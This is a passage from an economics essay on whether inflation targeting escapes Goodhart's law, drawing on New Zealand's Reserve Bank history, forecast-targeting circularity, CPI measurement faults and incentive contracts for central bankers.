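In the example with *x*, the loss of correlation was harmless because the bank could observe *x* directly. It would be a serious problem if the bank had to infer *x* from a signal that disappears when its policy succeeds.

In the 1990s several economists proposed something close to this. According to Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, Robert Hall and Gregory Mankiw described a central bank that would target the consensus of private forecasters, and others wanted the bank to fix the price of a futures contract on the consumer price index. The appeal is that private forecasters and traders know a great deal, they have money or reputations at stake, and the bank can't bias their forecasts in its own favour.

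Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed that a strict version of this usually cannot work. The problem goes roughly like this:

1. The bank promises to change interest rates whenever private forecasts of inflation differ from 2%, and everyone believes it.
2. Forecasters notice a building boom that would push inflation to 4% if the bank did nothing.
3. They expect the bank to deal with the boom, so they forecast 2%.
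4. The bank sees forecasts of 2% and leaves interest rates alone.
5. Inflation rises to 4%.

Forecasters who understood this would not forecast 2%. But if they forecast 4%, the bank would raise interest rates and inflation would be 2%, so that forecast would be wrong too. Economists say that such a policy has no rational expectations equilibrium, meaning that no forecast stays correct once the bank responds to it.

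A bank could try to escape by responding to small gaps instead of insisting on no gap at all. Say that for every point by which forecasts exceed 2%, it tightens enough to lower inflation by *h* points. Forecasters who know *x* and know the rule will forecast

forecast = x − h × (forecast − 2), so forecast − 2 = (x − 2) / (1 + h)

With *h* at 9 and *x* at 4%, the forecast is 2.2%. The bank responds to the 0.2-point gap by lowering inflation 1.8 points, and inflation is indeed 2.2%. This looks like a success, since it offsets 90% of the disturbance as in the earlier example, but the bank is now multiplying everything in the forecasts by 9, including the mistakes. If a survey overstates the true forecast by 0.1 points, inflation ends up 0.9 points too low. As the bank gets closer to strict targeting, the useful signal shrinks and the errors matter more. Bernanke and Woodford use a much more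 complex model, with slow-moving prices and shocks to both demand and supply, but they also conclude that policies close to strict targeting are likely to behave badly. Another problem they found with forecast-based rules more generally is that several different paths of inflation can each be consistent with the rule and with what everyone expects.

Errors in market forecasts are much larger than 0.1 points. One common measure of expected inflation is the gap in yield between ordinary government bonds and bonds that compensate investors for inflation. In *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices*, Bernanke (2004) said that between 0.35 and 1 percentage point of this gap pays investors for bearing inflation risk, and that this amount changes over time. In 2003 the ten-year measure fell by about 0.4 points and then rose by about 0.8 within a few months. He also warned that a central bank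 that tried to do whatever markets expected would end up in a "hall of mirrors".

Something similar could happen without any formal rule. The Money Illusion post *Mr. Bernanke*, addressed to the then chair of the Federal Reserve, describes markets rallying because traders expect the Fed to help the economy. The Fed sees the rally, concludes that the economy needs no help, and does nothing.

Woolsey, who defends the proposal, objects that Bernanke and Woodford assume every forecaster knows the one true model of the economy. If that were so, he says, the central bank could just hire one of them. Real forecasters disagree, so he would have the bank combine their views with its own. This is reasonable advice, but it does not remove the circularity, because forecasters who disagree about nearly everything else may still all assume that the bank will hit its target.

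A better reply is to ask traders which interest rate would achieve the target instead of what the outcome will be, as Sumner (2013) suggests in *A Market-Driven Nominal GDP Targeting Regime*. His own target is growth in nominal GDP, but the method would work for inflation. Traders place bets that take effect only if the central bank chooses a particular rate. If most of them expect growth above target at a rate of 2% and below target at 2.5%, and the bets balance at 2.25%, the bank sets 2.25% and cancels the bets tied to other rates. When a building boom starts, the rate at which the bets balance rises even if everyone is certain that the bank will succeed. Sumner reports that Bernanke and Woodford accepted that such a market could work. None existed when he wrote, so objections such as thin trading or manipulation by speculators were hard to test.

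Bernanke and Woodford propose that the bank rely on an explicit model of the economy, as inflation-targeting banks more or less do. Private forecasts can still supply useful information about particular shocks. The bank's own forecast will also tend to be 2%, but the bank knows what it assumed about oil prices, wages and spending, and can work out what would happen at a different interest rate.

A central bank can still reintroduce the circularity through its own model. King complains that the standard models came to assume central banks would do whatever was needed to return inflation to target, so people's expectations stayed at the target whatever the bank actually did. He calls this "misleading at best and dangerous at worst". In such a model, inflation falls partly because people trust the bank to act, so the bank seems to have less need to act. That may be one reason central banks in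 rich countries raised interest rates so late in the inflation surge, although they also badly misjudged how long the shortages would last.

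## Whether inflation is the goal or a proxy for the goal

Inflation targets have outlasted several of the statistical relations that central banks once relied on. One explanation is that Goodhart's law doesn't apply to them, because the law is about proxies and inflation may be what governments wanted to control all along. If so, the long life of inflation targets is not evidence against the claim that every proxy used as a target gets gamed.

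### The case for calling inflation the goal

Governments in the 1970s targeted the quantity of currency and bank deposits only because they thought controlling it would lead to low inflation. The policy failed when money growth stopped tracking inflation. From 1990 onwards, they targeted inflation itself. A central bank that brings inflation down to 2% just to meet its target has still done what the government wanted, so there is no separate proxy that targeting could make unreliable.

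If inflation is the goal itself, inflation targeting supports Goodhart's law, because it worked by getting rid of the proxy. CLU CERF defends inflation targets in this way, and Genberg comes close, writing that inflation "can perhaps be thought of as" an ultimate objective. Works in Progress similarly argues that inflation targets spread because money and other intermediate targets were "imperfect proxies" for what governments cared about.

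Genberg was right to hedge, because people use the word "inflation" loosely for several links in a chain:

1. the published change in the consumer price index;
2. the true change in the general level of prices;
3. price stability, meaning that people can make plans and sign contracts without worrying about inflation;
4. people's welfare.

If inflation is the goal in the fullest sense, a central bank that improves the published figure also improves people's welfare. This can fail if the figure mismeasures inflation, or if bringing inflation closer to target doesn't make people better off.

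### How well the index measures prices

A consumer price index tends to overstate inflation, partly because statisticians miss some improvements in quality and are slow to notice when people change what they buy. Suppose a household spends $50 a week on beef and $50 on chicken, and beef goes up 20%. The old basket now costs $110. If the household would be just as happy with less beef and more chicken for $108, its cost of living has risen 8%, but an index with a fixed basket rises 10%. In 1996 a commission under the economist Michael Boskin told the US Senate that the American CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year.

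An error like this does little harm if it stays constant, since a central bank that wants true inflation of 1% can aim for a published 2%. New Zealand's officials reasoned this way. *Part IV. New Zealand* quotes Peter Nicholl and David Archer, who wrote in 1992 that officials had judged measured inflation of 1% to be consistent with stable prices. But if statisticians improve their methods and the error shrinks from one point to half a point, the same 2% target allows true inflation of 1.5%, even though nobody has decided to loosen policy.

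New Zealand's CPI had a worse fault. It counted mortgage costs, so it rose when the Reserve Bank raised interest rates to fight inflation. The first Policy Targets Agreement, printed in the New Zealand Gazette, describes the CPI as "not an entirely suitable measure" of the prices of things households currently consume. A governor who cared only about the next headline figure could have cut interest rates, which would have lowered the index for a while and raised inflation later. Headline and underlying inflation occasionally moved in opposite directions.

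The published inflation figure is a proxy even for the change in prices. It is usually a good one, and the people who set New Zealand's target knew its main faults and tried to allow for them.

### New Zealand's wage and price freeze

Prices can also stop rising without becoming stable in any useful sense. New Zealand's inflation peaked at 17.2% in 1980. Robert Muldoon, who was prime minister and finance minister, ignored repeated advice to tighten monetary policy before the 1981 election. In 1982 he froze wages, prices, dividends and interest rates, and inflation briefly fell below 5%. The economy was also shrinking, which probably helped lower inflation.

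Labour won the 1984 election and lifted the wage freeze. Inflation then rose from 6.2% to 15.4% between 1984 and 1985, according to Works in Progress. It rose partly because the new government had also devalued the currency and a lot of foreign capital had flowed in, but two years of controls had not solved the country's inflation problem.

Muldoon may have been sincere. McDermott and Williams say that his government thought high inflation came mainly from rising costs, such as wage settlements, and not from loose monetary policy. On that theory, a freeze would address the cause. There was also no inflation target to game in 1982. But inflation can be a proxy even if no one games it, as long as the measured rate can diverge from the goal, as it did in New Zealand.

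The index itself was probably fairly accurate during the freeze, since shops did charge the frozen prices (though a firm that cannot raise its price can make the product worse, which statisticians may miss). But steady prices were no longer a sign of ordinary price stability, in which firms are free to change their prices and mostly see no reason to. Firms have plenty of reasons to change prices during a freeze but are not allowed to. If timber becomes scarce, for example, its price can't rise, so builders have to queue for it.

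Someone who thinks inflation is the goal could answer that governments want low inflation over the long run, which a freeze doesn't deliver. This is a good answer, but it changes the target from current inflation to long-run inflation. The first Policy Targets Agreement required the governor both to get inflation into the range and to leave conditions that would keep prices stable after his term ended. Statisticians can measure inflation every quarter, but it takes years to see whether prices stay stable, so in the meantime the finance minister has to rely on the current figure and on judgement.

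### Inflation in a formula for welfare

Even actual price stability might be only a means to something else. According to McDermott and Williams, the wording of the 1996 Policy Targets Agreement made it more explicit that price stability was the best contribution monetary policy could make to growth and employment, "rather than simply being an end in and of itself". Genberg also wants price stability for its effects. It makes prices easier to compare and long-term investment less risky, and it stops inflation from moving wealth between people who never agreed to it.

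Economic theory gives inflation a more direct place in welfare. Woodford (2001), in *Inflation Stabilization and Welfare*, starts with households that care only about what they consume and how much they work. From their preferences he derives a loss function, a formula for how far policy leaves people from the best they could have. In one standard version, the loss in each period is

L = π² + λ(x − x*)²

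- π is inflation.
- x is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy would produce if every firm could change its prices at any time.
- x* is the best output gap for households. It is slightly above zero because firms with market power produce too little.
- λ is the weight on output relative to inflation.

Squaring the terms means that one large miss does more harm than several small ones.

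Inflation enters the formula because firms change their prices at different times. Suppose there are two identical bakeries, and one changes its prices every January and the other every July. At 10% inflation, bread costs about 5% more at whichever bakery changed its prices most recently. Some customers move to the other bakery, which is cheaper only because its prices are older. One baker is then overworked and the other has too little to do, which is a wasteful way to make the same amount of bread. At 2% inflation, the price difference is about 1%. The waste grows roughly with the square of the difference, so it is about 25 times as large at 10% inflation as at 2%.

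The weight λ equals the slope of the Phillips curve divided by a measure of how readily customers switch between products. When they switch readily, out-of-date prices do more damage, so inflation matters more relative to output. Woodford estimates λ at about 0.05 for the United States, whereas other economists had often assumed it was 1. If λ is 0.05, inflation of 1% does as much harm as output about 4.5% away from its best level, compared with 1% away if λ is 1.

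This seems to make inflation part of the goal, with a large weight. But the households in the model mind the waste, not inflation itself, and inflation squared is a good measure of the waste only if firms set prices in a particular way. Woodford also considers an economy in which some firms change their prices freely and the rest set them one period ahead. There, only unexpected inflation is wasteful, and a steady 10% that everyone expected would cause no waste. In Muldoon's freeze, by contrast, inflation close to zero would have made the first term almost perfect while prices became more and more misaligned.

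The small weight on output is also less convincing than it looks, because the model assumes that unemployment doesn't hurt some households more than others. It has either one representative household or many households that fully insure each other against lost income. If we think unemployment is bad partly because it falls heavily on a few people, the weight should be higher.

Woodford concludes that completely stable prices can be optimal under certain conditions, but not in more complicated and probably more realistic settings. Benigno and Woodford's *Inflation Stabilization and Welfare: The Case of a Distorted Steady State* also points out that the earlier derivations assumed that the government pays a subsidy to cancel the effects of firms' market power, which no real government does.

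### What inflation costs people

Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and two colleagues tested whether high inflation pushes prices further out of line in *The Elusive Costs of Inflation* (2018). In standard models, raising inflation from 0 to 10% does at least ten times as much harm as the ups and downs of the business cycle, nearly all of it through misaligned prices. The researchers assembled data on individual American prices going back to the high inflation of the late 1970s. If prices had drifted further out of line in those years, firms should have made bigger changes when they adjusted them. But the typical price change was no bigger than in later years of low inflation. Firms seem to have changed their prices more often instead.

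This is a serious problem for the theory, because misaligned prices are the only reason inflation appears in the formula. Inflation can still do harm, since frequent price changes take time and effort, and the study doesn't measure the other costs on Genberg's list. If prices unexpectedly rise 10%, for instance, a pensioner's savings buy about 9% less, and whoever borrowed the money gains.

For *Why Do We Dislike Inflation?* (2024), Stefanie Stantcheva asked Americans what bothered them about inflation. Their main complaint was that pay did not keep up with prices. People who had received a raise tended to credit their own work rather than inflation, so they saw higher prices as a pure loss. Many also found inflation stressful. Few thought that bringing it down would require higher unemployment.

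If people mainly want their pay to go further, inflation is a poor proxy for what they want. Someone whose pay rises 6% while prices rise 4% is better off than someone whose pay and prices don't change. Part of people's dislike of inflation may therefore rest on a mistake about where raises come from. But the stress they feel about inflation is real even if the reasoning behind it is wrong, so a government that cares about how people feel has some reason to want low inflation for its own sake. Low inflation seems to be a small part of what people ultimately want, and also a way to get many of the other things they want.

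Most economists don't regard price stability as the whole goal, even for a central bank. *What should the inflation target be*, a report on the views of about 600 economists, found that only about 14% supported it as the sole objective.

### Jobs and interest rates in New Zealand

New Zealand's law gave the Reserve Bank a single objective, and unemployment rose from 6.4% to 11% while the Bank pursued it. Tight monetary policy surely accounted for some of the increase, but the government was also laying off many workers for other reasons. Its reforms cut the state railways alone from 21,000 employees to 5,000. Even the country's financial sector, which might have been expected to favour low inflation, called the 0 to 2% range a dangerous "obsession".

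Whether lower inflation is worth the lost output depends a lot on the weight in Woodford's formula. Suppose an economy loses 9% of its output for one year, and inflation falls permanently from 5% to 1%. For simplicity, suppose also that the best output gap is zero.

| | Weight of 0.05 | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One-off loss from lower output | 4 | 81 |
| Yearly gain from lower inflation | 24 | 24 |
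| Time to make up the loss | about two months | nearly three and a half years |

The policy eventually produces a net benefit with either weight, but that is little comfort to someone who lost a job at 55 and never found another. The formula also cannot count such a person separately.

Once inflation was low, the narrow target range caused a different problem because it contributed to large swings in interest rates. *Part IV. New Zealand* follows the interest rate on ninety-day bank bills, a good guide to how tight policy was. The rate fell from 14.6% in August 1990 to 6.6% by the middle of 1992 and below 5% in December 1993, then jumped from 5.5% to 9.5% during the second half of 1994. Some of these swings came from the economy itself, but the Bank also had to react strongly to keep inflation inside a two-point band. In late September 1991, for example, it began to ease policy sharply because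 it expected underlying inflation in 1992 to fall below its 1.5 to 3.5% range for that year.

Much of New Zealand's inflation in the mid-1990s came from a construction boom, especially in Auckland, where building costs rose 11.8% in the year to March 1995. Higher interest rates pushed up the currency, which hurt exporters but did little to slow Auckland's builders.

The usual reply is that central banks no longer behave like this. Under flexible inflation targeting, a bank brings inflation back to target gradually if doing it quickly would cause too much damage elsewhere. Under New Zealand's 1999 agreement, the Bank was to avoid "unnecessary instability in output, interest rates and the exchange rate". During the financial crisis, the Bank cut its interest rate by 5.75 percentage points between June 2008 and June 2009 to support the economy, even though higher oil prices had pushed inflation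 well above the target range in 2008. Longer-term inflation expectations stayed within the range. *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting* cites a 2025 study of 36 inflation-targeting frameworks that found most of them flexible.

Flexible targeting is a good answer to the charge that central banks care only about inflation, but it weakens the claim that inflation is the goal, because a bank would have no reason to miss its goal on purpose. The escape clauses in New Zealand's agreements had the same implication from the start. *Part IV. New Zealand* quotes the economist Ralph Bryant, who thought the clauses' fundamental rationale was that the Bank should pay attention to output and employment in certain circumstances. It is more plausible that inflation is one goal among several, but then hitting the inflation target isn't enough to show that policy served people well.

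### Low inflation and rising asset prices

A central bank can also meet its inflation target while problems develop in markets that the consumer price index does not cover. The Swedish economist Axel Leijonhufvud made this criticism in June 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis, in a column that Naked Capitalism's *Perils of Inflation Targeting* (2007) reposted.

No central bank knows the correct interest rate, so it has to watch inflation and adjust. Leijonhufvud argued that this works only if inflation responds when the rate is wrong, and he thought that in the United States it had stopped responding. Other countries were preventing their currencies from rising against the dollar, and competition from their exports kept American consumer prices down even though the Federal Reserve's policy was much too loose. The Fed took low inflation as a sign that its interest rate was about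 right, while cheap credit pushed up asset prices and lenders became less careful. In a 2008 column for VoxEU, he blamed this failure for a large part of the financial crisis.

David Beckworth reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Inflation Targeting: A Monetary Policy Regime Whose Time Has Come and Gone*, a study for the Mercatus Center. Suppose new technology cuts firms' costs so much that prices would naturally fall by 1%. A central bank with a 2% target will lower interest rates to push inflation up, although nothing is wrong with the economy, and households and firms will borrow more than they should. Beckworth thinks the Fed did this from the late 1990s until about 2004. Issing (2011), in *Lessons for Monetary Policy*, also warns that ignoring the relation between monetary policy and asset prices can lead to financial instability.

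Leijonhufvud deserves credit for the early warning, but some of his predictions were wrong. In 2007 he thought problems in the wider economy were more likely to cause trouble in financial markets than the other way round, and in 2008 he predicted a period of stagflation. Instead, a financial collapse caused a deep recession, and inflation fell. The charge is also weaker because the Fed had no official inflation target at the time, although Beckworth says it had implicitly aimed at about 2% since the early 1990s. Canada did have an official target, and none of its large banks failed. Low inflation probably did encourage the Fed to keep interest rates too low for too long, but poor regulation of mortgages and banks seems at least as important.

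This suggests leaving asset prices to regulators. Bhalla, Bhasin and Loungani report that central banks responded to rising house prices first with limits on lending, so that they could keep using interest rates to manage inflation and output. New Zealand's 2012 agreement told the Reserve Bank to monitor asset prices and have regard to the soundness of the financial system. In October 2013 the Bank restricted mortgages that were large relative to the value of the home. At first the restrictions also suited monetary policy, because the Bank expected inflation to rise. When the outlook for inflation weakened, the two policies began to have opposing effects on the economy.

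Beckworth objects that such rules don't fix the underlying fault, and he wants central banks to stabilise the growth of total spending instead. Woodford's *Inflation Targeting: Fix It, Don't Scrap It* (2013) argues against replacing the framework. The drastic measures that central banks took in the crisis had already raised doubts about their long-run intentions, and dropping a trusted framework would make those doubts worse. Both sides accept that the existing framework needed improvement, so neither treats a good inflation figure as proof that monetary policy is going well.

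### When "the goal" is just a name for success

The argument becomes circular if people call a target the goal whenever it lasts and a proxy whenever it fails, because then no target can count against Goodhart's law. If inflation targeting had collapsed in the 1990s because governments kept freezing prices, defenders of the law could have quoted the first Policy Targets Agreement on the faults of the CPI and said that inflation had obviously been a proxy all along.

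Some people called inflation the goal before they knew how inflation targeting would turn out. In 1992 a Reserve Bank of New Zealand article described a target for the "final inflation objective" as better than an intermediate target for money. But economists disagreed about the label. *Part IV. New Zealand*, written five years later, describes inflation as the only variable to which the Bank had given "intermediate target status", and says the country chose it just because it was the most practical anchor available.

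CLU CERF's version of the argument defines the goal by the central bank's mandate, which seems to avoid the problem. The European Central Bank's mandate is low and stable inflation, so inflation is its objective whether or not the target works. But a legislature can write anything into a mandate, whether or not achieving it would do anyone any good. If Canada's parliament had passed a law in 1975 making M1 growth the central bank's only purpose, M1 growth would have become the goal in this sense, and Canadians would still have had high inflation.

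### A test that works in advance

A better approach is to judge how close a target is to the goal before anyone knows whether it will succeed. This involves stating the goal, listing every available way to move the number, and checking whether each would achieve the goal. If they all would, the target is as good as the goal. Otherwise it is a proxy, and the easier it is to move the number without achieving the goal, the worse the proxy.

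Suppose that what we want is lasting price stability.

| Way to lower published inflation | Would it deliver lasting price stability? |
|---|---|
| Raise interest rates | Usually, after a delay |
| Freeze wages and prices | No, they tend to catch up when the freeze ends |
| Make state companies hold down their prices | No, for the same reason |
| Cut a sales tax | No, it lowers inflation for only about a year |
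| Cut interest rates when the index includes mortgage costs | No, inflation rises later |
| Publish a false figure | No |

Inflation fails the test, and people could have known this in 1990. New Zealand had already tried a price freeze, a new sales tax had raised its measured inflation in 1986, and the first agreement covered the mortgage problem in detail. Inflation was therefore a proxy by a standard that doesn't depend on later results, so the success of inflation targeting can count as a counterexample to the claim that every proxy gets gamed once it becomes a target.

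Inflation was still a much closer proxy for the goal than the money supply was. Raising interest rates is the normal way to hit an inflation target, and it does reduce inflation. Canada normally raised rates to hit its M1 target too, but this mostly led people to move their deposits and did much less to slow their spending. Cheating on an inflation target is also hard to sustain, because most methods lower the figure for only a year or two. Inflation targeting is therefore weak evidence about looser proxies, such as hospital waiting times, which staff can make look shorter indefinitely by starting the clock late.

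The answer also depends on how we state the goal at the start. If the goal is people's welfare, even raising interest rates does not clearly pass, since it may lower inflation while causing a long recession. The list may also be incomplete. Nobody in Canada in 1975 could have listed chequing accounts that paid daily interest, because no bank offered one until years later. One bad entry is enough to show that a target is a proxy, but finding none may only mean that nobody has thought of the right trick yet.

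## Features of the arrangement that may explain why gaming stayed limited

Closeness to the goal does not fully protect an inflation target from gaming. Brazil's target was about as close to the goal as Canada's, but Brazil's government still held down prices to meet it. The rules around a target probably matter too, since some make cheating harder and others make it less tempting. An honest figure is weaker evidence against Goodhart's law if nobody had much reason to falsify it.

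### Who measures inflation

Having a separate agency measure inflation may have limited gaming by the central bank. In New Zealand, Statistics New Zealand compiles the CPI, and an episode in January 2000 suggests that the central bank did not even see the figure early. Less than two hours after the Bank raised its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, the Government Statistician announced that inflation in the December quarter had been well below the Bank's published estimate. Brash (2000), in *Inflation targeting in New Zealand, 1988-2000*, admitted that the timing had damaged the Bank's credibility.

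But separate measurement can't fully explain New Zealand's record, because in the early 1990s the Bank itself calculated underlying inflation, the figure used to judge whether it had met its target. Brash, in *Inflation targeting 14 years on*, concedes that this created a "perception problem". The economist Carl Walsh went further in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995), writing that the Bank's redefinitions of inflation suggested it could get around the 1989 Act's careful accountability provisions. At the time, the Bank was forecasting that headline inflation would exceed 3% and that underlying inflation would peak at 1.9%, just below the ceiling. Walsh's suspicion was reasonable, but a few months later the Bank reported underlying inflation of 2.2%, above the ceiling.

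Partial separation between the central bank and the price index may have been enough to limit gaming. The Bank excluded items from an index it did not control, so outsiders could see how much it had taken out. But Argentina's experience shows that this separation helps only if ministers do not interfere with the index either.

### Ranges, time horizons and exceptions

Inflation can be too low as well as too high for a central bank to meet its target, whereas a hospital with a waiting-time target always looks better if its waiting times are shorter. *A Snapshot of Inflation Targeting in its Adolescence* (Kuttner, 2004) lists the targets of 21 countries, including the seven earliest adopters that still had one. All seven aimed at a point or a range above zero. A central bank with a 2% target and true inflation of 2% would gain nothing by publishing 0%, so it has no reason to understate inflation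 by a wide margin.

A central bank may still have a reason to cheat a little when its target has a hard edge. Inflation of 6.6% rather than 6.4% hardly matters to shoppers, but in Brazil it meant that the head of the central bank had to write a letter of explanation. New Zealand's early target also had hard edges, and Sherwin says that this encouraged the Bank to look for more precise ways of calculating underlying inflation. By 1999 the agreement had softened the edges by accepting that inflation would sometimes fall outside the range. When it did, the Bank had to give satisfactory reasons, which its non-executive directors judged.

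Judging inflation over several years is a better safeguard against the kind of gaming that happened in Brazil. Suppose inflation would otherwise be 5% this year and next, and the target is at most 4.5%. The government holds down fuel prices this year, which lowers inflation to 4%, and lets them catch up next year, which raises inflation to about 6%. Inflation meets the target if only this year counts, but not if the two-year average counts, because that average is still about 5%.

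Australia's target is an average of 2 to 3% over the business cycle, and in 2004 Britain and Canada aimed to be on target about two years ahead. Brazil's target applied to each calendar year. This contrast fits the argument that a long horizon limits gaming, but it is weak evidence because Brazil differs from the other three countries in too many other ways. A long horizon also can't explain why New Zealand's central bank behaved well in the early 1990s, when it was looking only about a year ahead.

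Written exceptions may also reduce the temptation to cheat. A governor who can point to an agreed list of exceptions doesn't need to hide the effect of an oil shock. Walsh notes that the developments on New Zealand's list all affected supply, so the Bank could not use the list to excuse inflation caused by its own loose policy. The Bank did decide which shocks to exclude, which was a weakness, but it seems to have done so with some restraint. By 1997 it had never used the exception for natural disasters, according to *Part IV. New Zealand*.

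### Publishing reasons and changes to the target

Voters did not know that Muldoon had ignored the central bank's advice before the 1981 election, because the Bank had given that advice in confidence. The 1989 Act requires the Bank to publish its view of inflation, and how it plans to respond, at least every six months.

Brash (2008), in *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation*, argues that having to justify his decisions publicly would have stopped him from helping his old party. He had stood for Parliament for the National Party in 1981, and in 1996 he was keeping interest rates high while a National government faced an election. To lower them, he would have had to publish a case that the inflation outlook justified it, and convince both his own staff and dozens of financial-market economists. He thinks that if they had suspected a political motive, investors would have moved money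 out of the country and interest rates would probably have risen.

Brash is not a neutral witness, and he says he was never tempted, so the rule did not have to restrain him. But the argument is plausible, because outside economists had their own data and could profit by spotting a false claim. They are less useful when everyone makes the same mistake, as when forecasters in rich countries expected inflation to return to target by itself.

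Ministers can renegotiate or override New Zealand's target, but they have to publish the change. Brash predicted that if a minister told the Bank to ignore inflation and pursue growth, most interest rates would rise immediately and the currency would fall sharply. The written agreement also shielded the Bank from complaints, because a minister who had agreed to a 2% target could not easily object to the interest rates needed to reach it. In 2008 Brash could not recall any politician from the governing party criticising the Bank for keeping policy too tight during his 14 years as governor. Without such criticism, a governor has less reason to make the inflation figure look better than it is.

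The New Zealand government raised the ceiling of its inflation target in 1996, even though it had to do so publicly. Walsh (1995), in *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?*, had pointed out that a government able to renegotiate the target has an incentive to set it too high. Openness therefore seems to protect the inflation figure better than it protects the target.

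### Goodhart's advice on pay

One way to make a target matter is to pay people for hitting it. Goodhart himself recommended this to New Zealand's central bank, as Reddell recounts in Croaking Cassandra's *An expert weighed in on Reserve Bank reform*.

In November 1986 the Bank received a senior Treasury adviser's proposal to turn it into a state-owned enterprise, run much like a company. The Bank's board wanted an independent opinion, and Goodhart wrote a six-page one for its March 1987 meeting. He opposed having a central bank try to maximise profits, but he thought the Bank should choose its own inflation target. He also suggested paying a range of senior staff partly in options that would be worth something only if the Bank met the target.

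The proposal is surprising coming from Goodhart himself. A bonus would have given staff a reason to choose an easy target and, if inflation came out slightly above it, to find something to exclude from the measure. An all-or-nothing bonus makes this worse, because missing the target by a tenth of a percentage point can mean losing the whole payment.

Reddell instead objects that a private company operates in a market it can't control, whereas a central bank can do whatever it takes to reduce inflation, however many people lose their jobs. Goodhart's paper did not mention lost output. Reddell thinks it would have been politically impossible to pay central bankers a bonus for something that raised unemployment, at least for a while.

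Officials did not adopt the idea, but according to a history quoted by Goodhart and Freedman (2010) in *The Political Economy of Inflation Targets*, they consulted Goodhart and the economists David Laidler and Allan Meltzer on parts of the later reforms. In 1989 Goodhart gave evidence to the select committee and supported the bill in public, when most of New Zealand's academic macroeconomists were at least sceptical. But the bill left out the options and did not let the Bank choose its own target, so his support for it is little evidence for or against performance pay. The governor's salary never depended on inflation, though many people later came to believe it did, and the Bank's staff spent a lot of time correcting them.

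### Walsh's contract

Economists soon developed a more careful version of performance pay to correct time inconsistency, which gives a central bank an incentive to create more inflation than it promised.

Take the loss function from Woodford's work, L = π² + λ(x − x*)². Let π now be the number of points by which inflation exceeds its best rate, and suppose that output rises only when inflation is higher than people expected:

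x = π − expected π

Let λ be 0.5 and x* be 4%. If everyone expects π to be zero, the central banker can do better by surprising them, because a little inflation costs almost nothing and moves output towards 4%. But people can work this out, so they expect more inflation, and the banker has to go further to surprise them. This stops at

π = λx* = 2

At that point, more inflation would do as much harm as good. Inflation is two points too high, but output is no higher than before, because everyone expected the inflation.

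Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that a simple contract can remove this bias. The banker loses a fixed amount for every point of inflation:

reward = fixed amount − tπ

In the example, the right penalty is t = 2λx* = 4, measured in the same units as the loss. This penalty cancels the benefit of the first small surprise, so the banker no longer wants to create one. People can then expect π to be zero and be right on average.

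The contract also leaves the banker free to respond to bad luck. If a poor harvest cuts output by 3%, the best response in this example is to let inflation rise by one point, and the banker does so with or without the contract. A penalty that grew with the square of inflation would make the banker too reluctant to allow that rise.

The contract depends on two assumptions. First, the banker has to care about jobs and inflation as much as society does. A banker who cared only about the reward would keep pushing inflation down well after prices had started falling, because the contract rewards every further reduction. Second, the banker must be able to lower the figure only through monetary policy. Otherwise, excluding petrol from the index could earn the same reward as reducing inflation. The contract is meant to prevent broken promises, and it could increase the temptation to manipulate the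 measure.

Walsh recommended weak incentives, perhaps with some limits on the central bank's freedom, when the bank has several objectives and its performance is hard to measure, as in the short run. Strong rewards make more sense over longer periods, when monetary policy mostly affects prices. Lars Svensson compared such contracts with inflation targets and found that targets appeared much easier to implement (Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, \`Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*).

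### Why strong rewards can backfire

The best-known argument for weak incentives comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They began with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure. Some teachers may also cheat. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography class answers to a state test in order to improve her own performance rating.

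In the model, a worker divides their attention between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. If we ignore the risk that the worker bears, the best rate of reward for the measured task is

reward rate = B₁ − B₂ × d

- B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task.
- B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task.
- d is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort.

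Suppose an extra hour spent on test preparation is worth $10 to a school and takes half an hour away from teaching students to write. If writing lessons are worth $16 an hour, the best reward is $10 − $8 = $2. If they are worth $24 an hour, the formula gives −$2, so the school should not pay for test scores.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a fixed wage can be best even when a perfectly good measure is available. Imagine a builder who cares only about total hours, not how they are divided between speed and careful work. The homeowner can measure speed but not care, and the job is worthless without care. A bonus for speed, however small, makes every hour of care cost the builder money, so the builder puts everything into speed. With a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to prefer one to the other and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. (This requires that people do some work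 without a bonus, which the model assumes and which seems true of most central bankers.)

New Zealand's central bank had other important duties that were harder to measure than inflation, and a large bonus for low inflation would not have rewarded them. It supervised the banks, a task that takes up almost half of the 1989 Act's 192 clauses, according to Sherwin. It also had to avoid damaging the economy more than necessary.

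Even without a bonus, the target may have distorted the Bank's attention. The Bank estimated that a 1% change in the exchange rate changed consumer prices by about 0.4% over the following year or so. A stronger currency was therefore a quick way to lower the next few inflation figures, although it hurt exporters. Sherwin suspects that the strict target encouraged the Bank to rely on this effect and to look less far ahead. Brash gives a more innocent explanation, and both may be right. He says that in the late 1980s the Bank had a reasonable estimate of how the exchange rate affected prices but not of how interest rates did.

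### The threat of dismissal

The Bank's incentives had some force, because the governor could lose the job for failing. When Brash asked the minister responsible for the bill why the agreement would be with the governor and not with the whole Bank, the minister replied that the government couldn't fire the whole Bank but could fire him.

Walsh interprets the Act as a dismissal rule, which can work much like his contract. The government fires the governor if inflation exceeds a critical level, which depends on supply shocks and errors in the index. On this interpretation, the threat of dismissal could have been real even though Brash kept his job after the 2.2% figure in 1995, because the miss was small and partly due to bad weather.

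But it probably did show later governors that a small miss would not cost them the job. The finance minister had already avoided the question of dismissal once. When private forecasters predicted that inflation would exceed the ceiling in mid-1995, journalists asked whether Brash would be dismissed. The minister replied that the Bank's own forecasts gave no grounds for expecting a miss. This answer made the Bank's forecasts more important to the governor's job, which may have weakened the Bank's incentive to forecast honestly.

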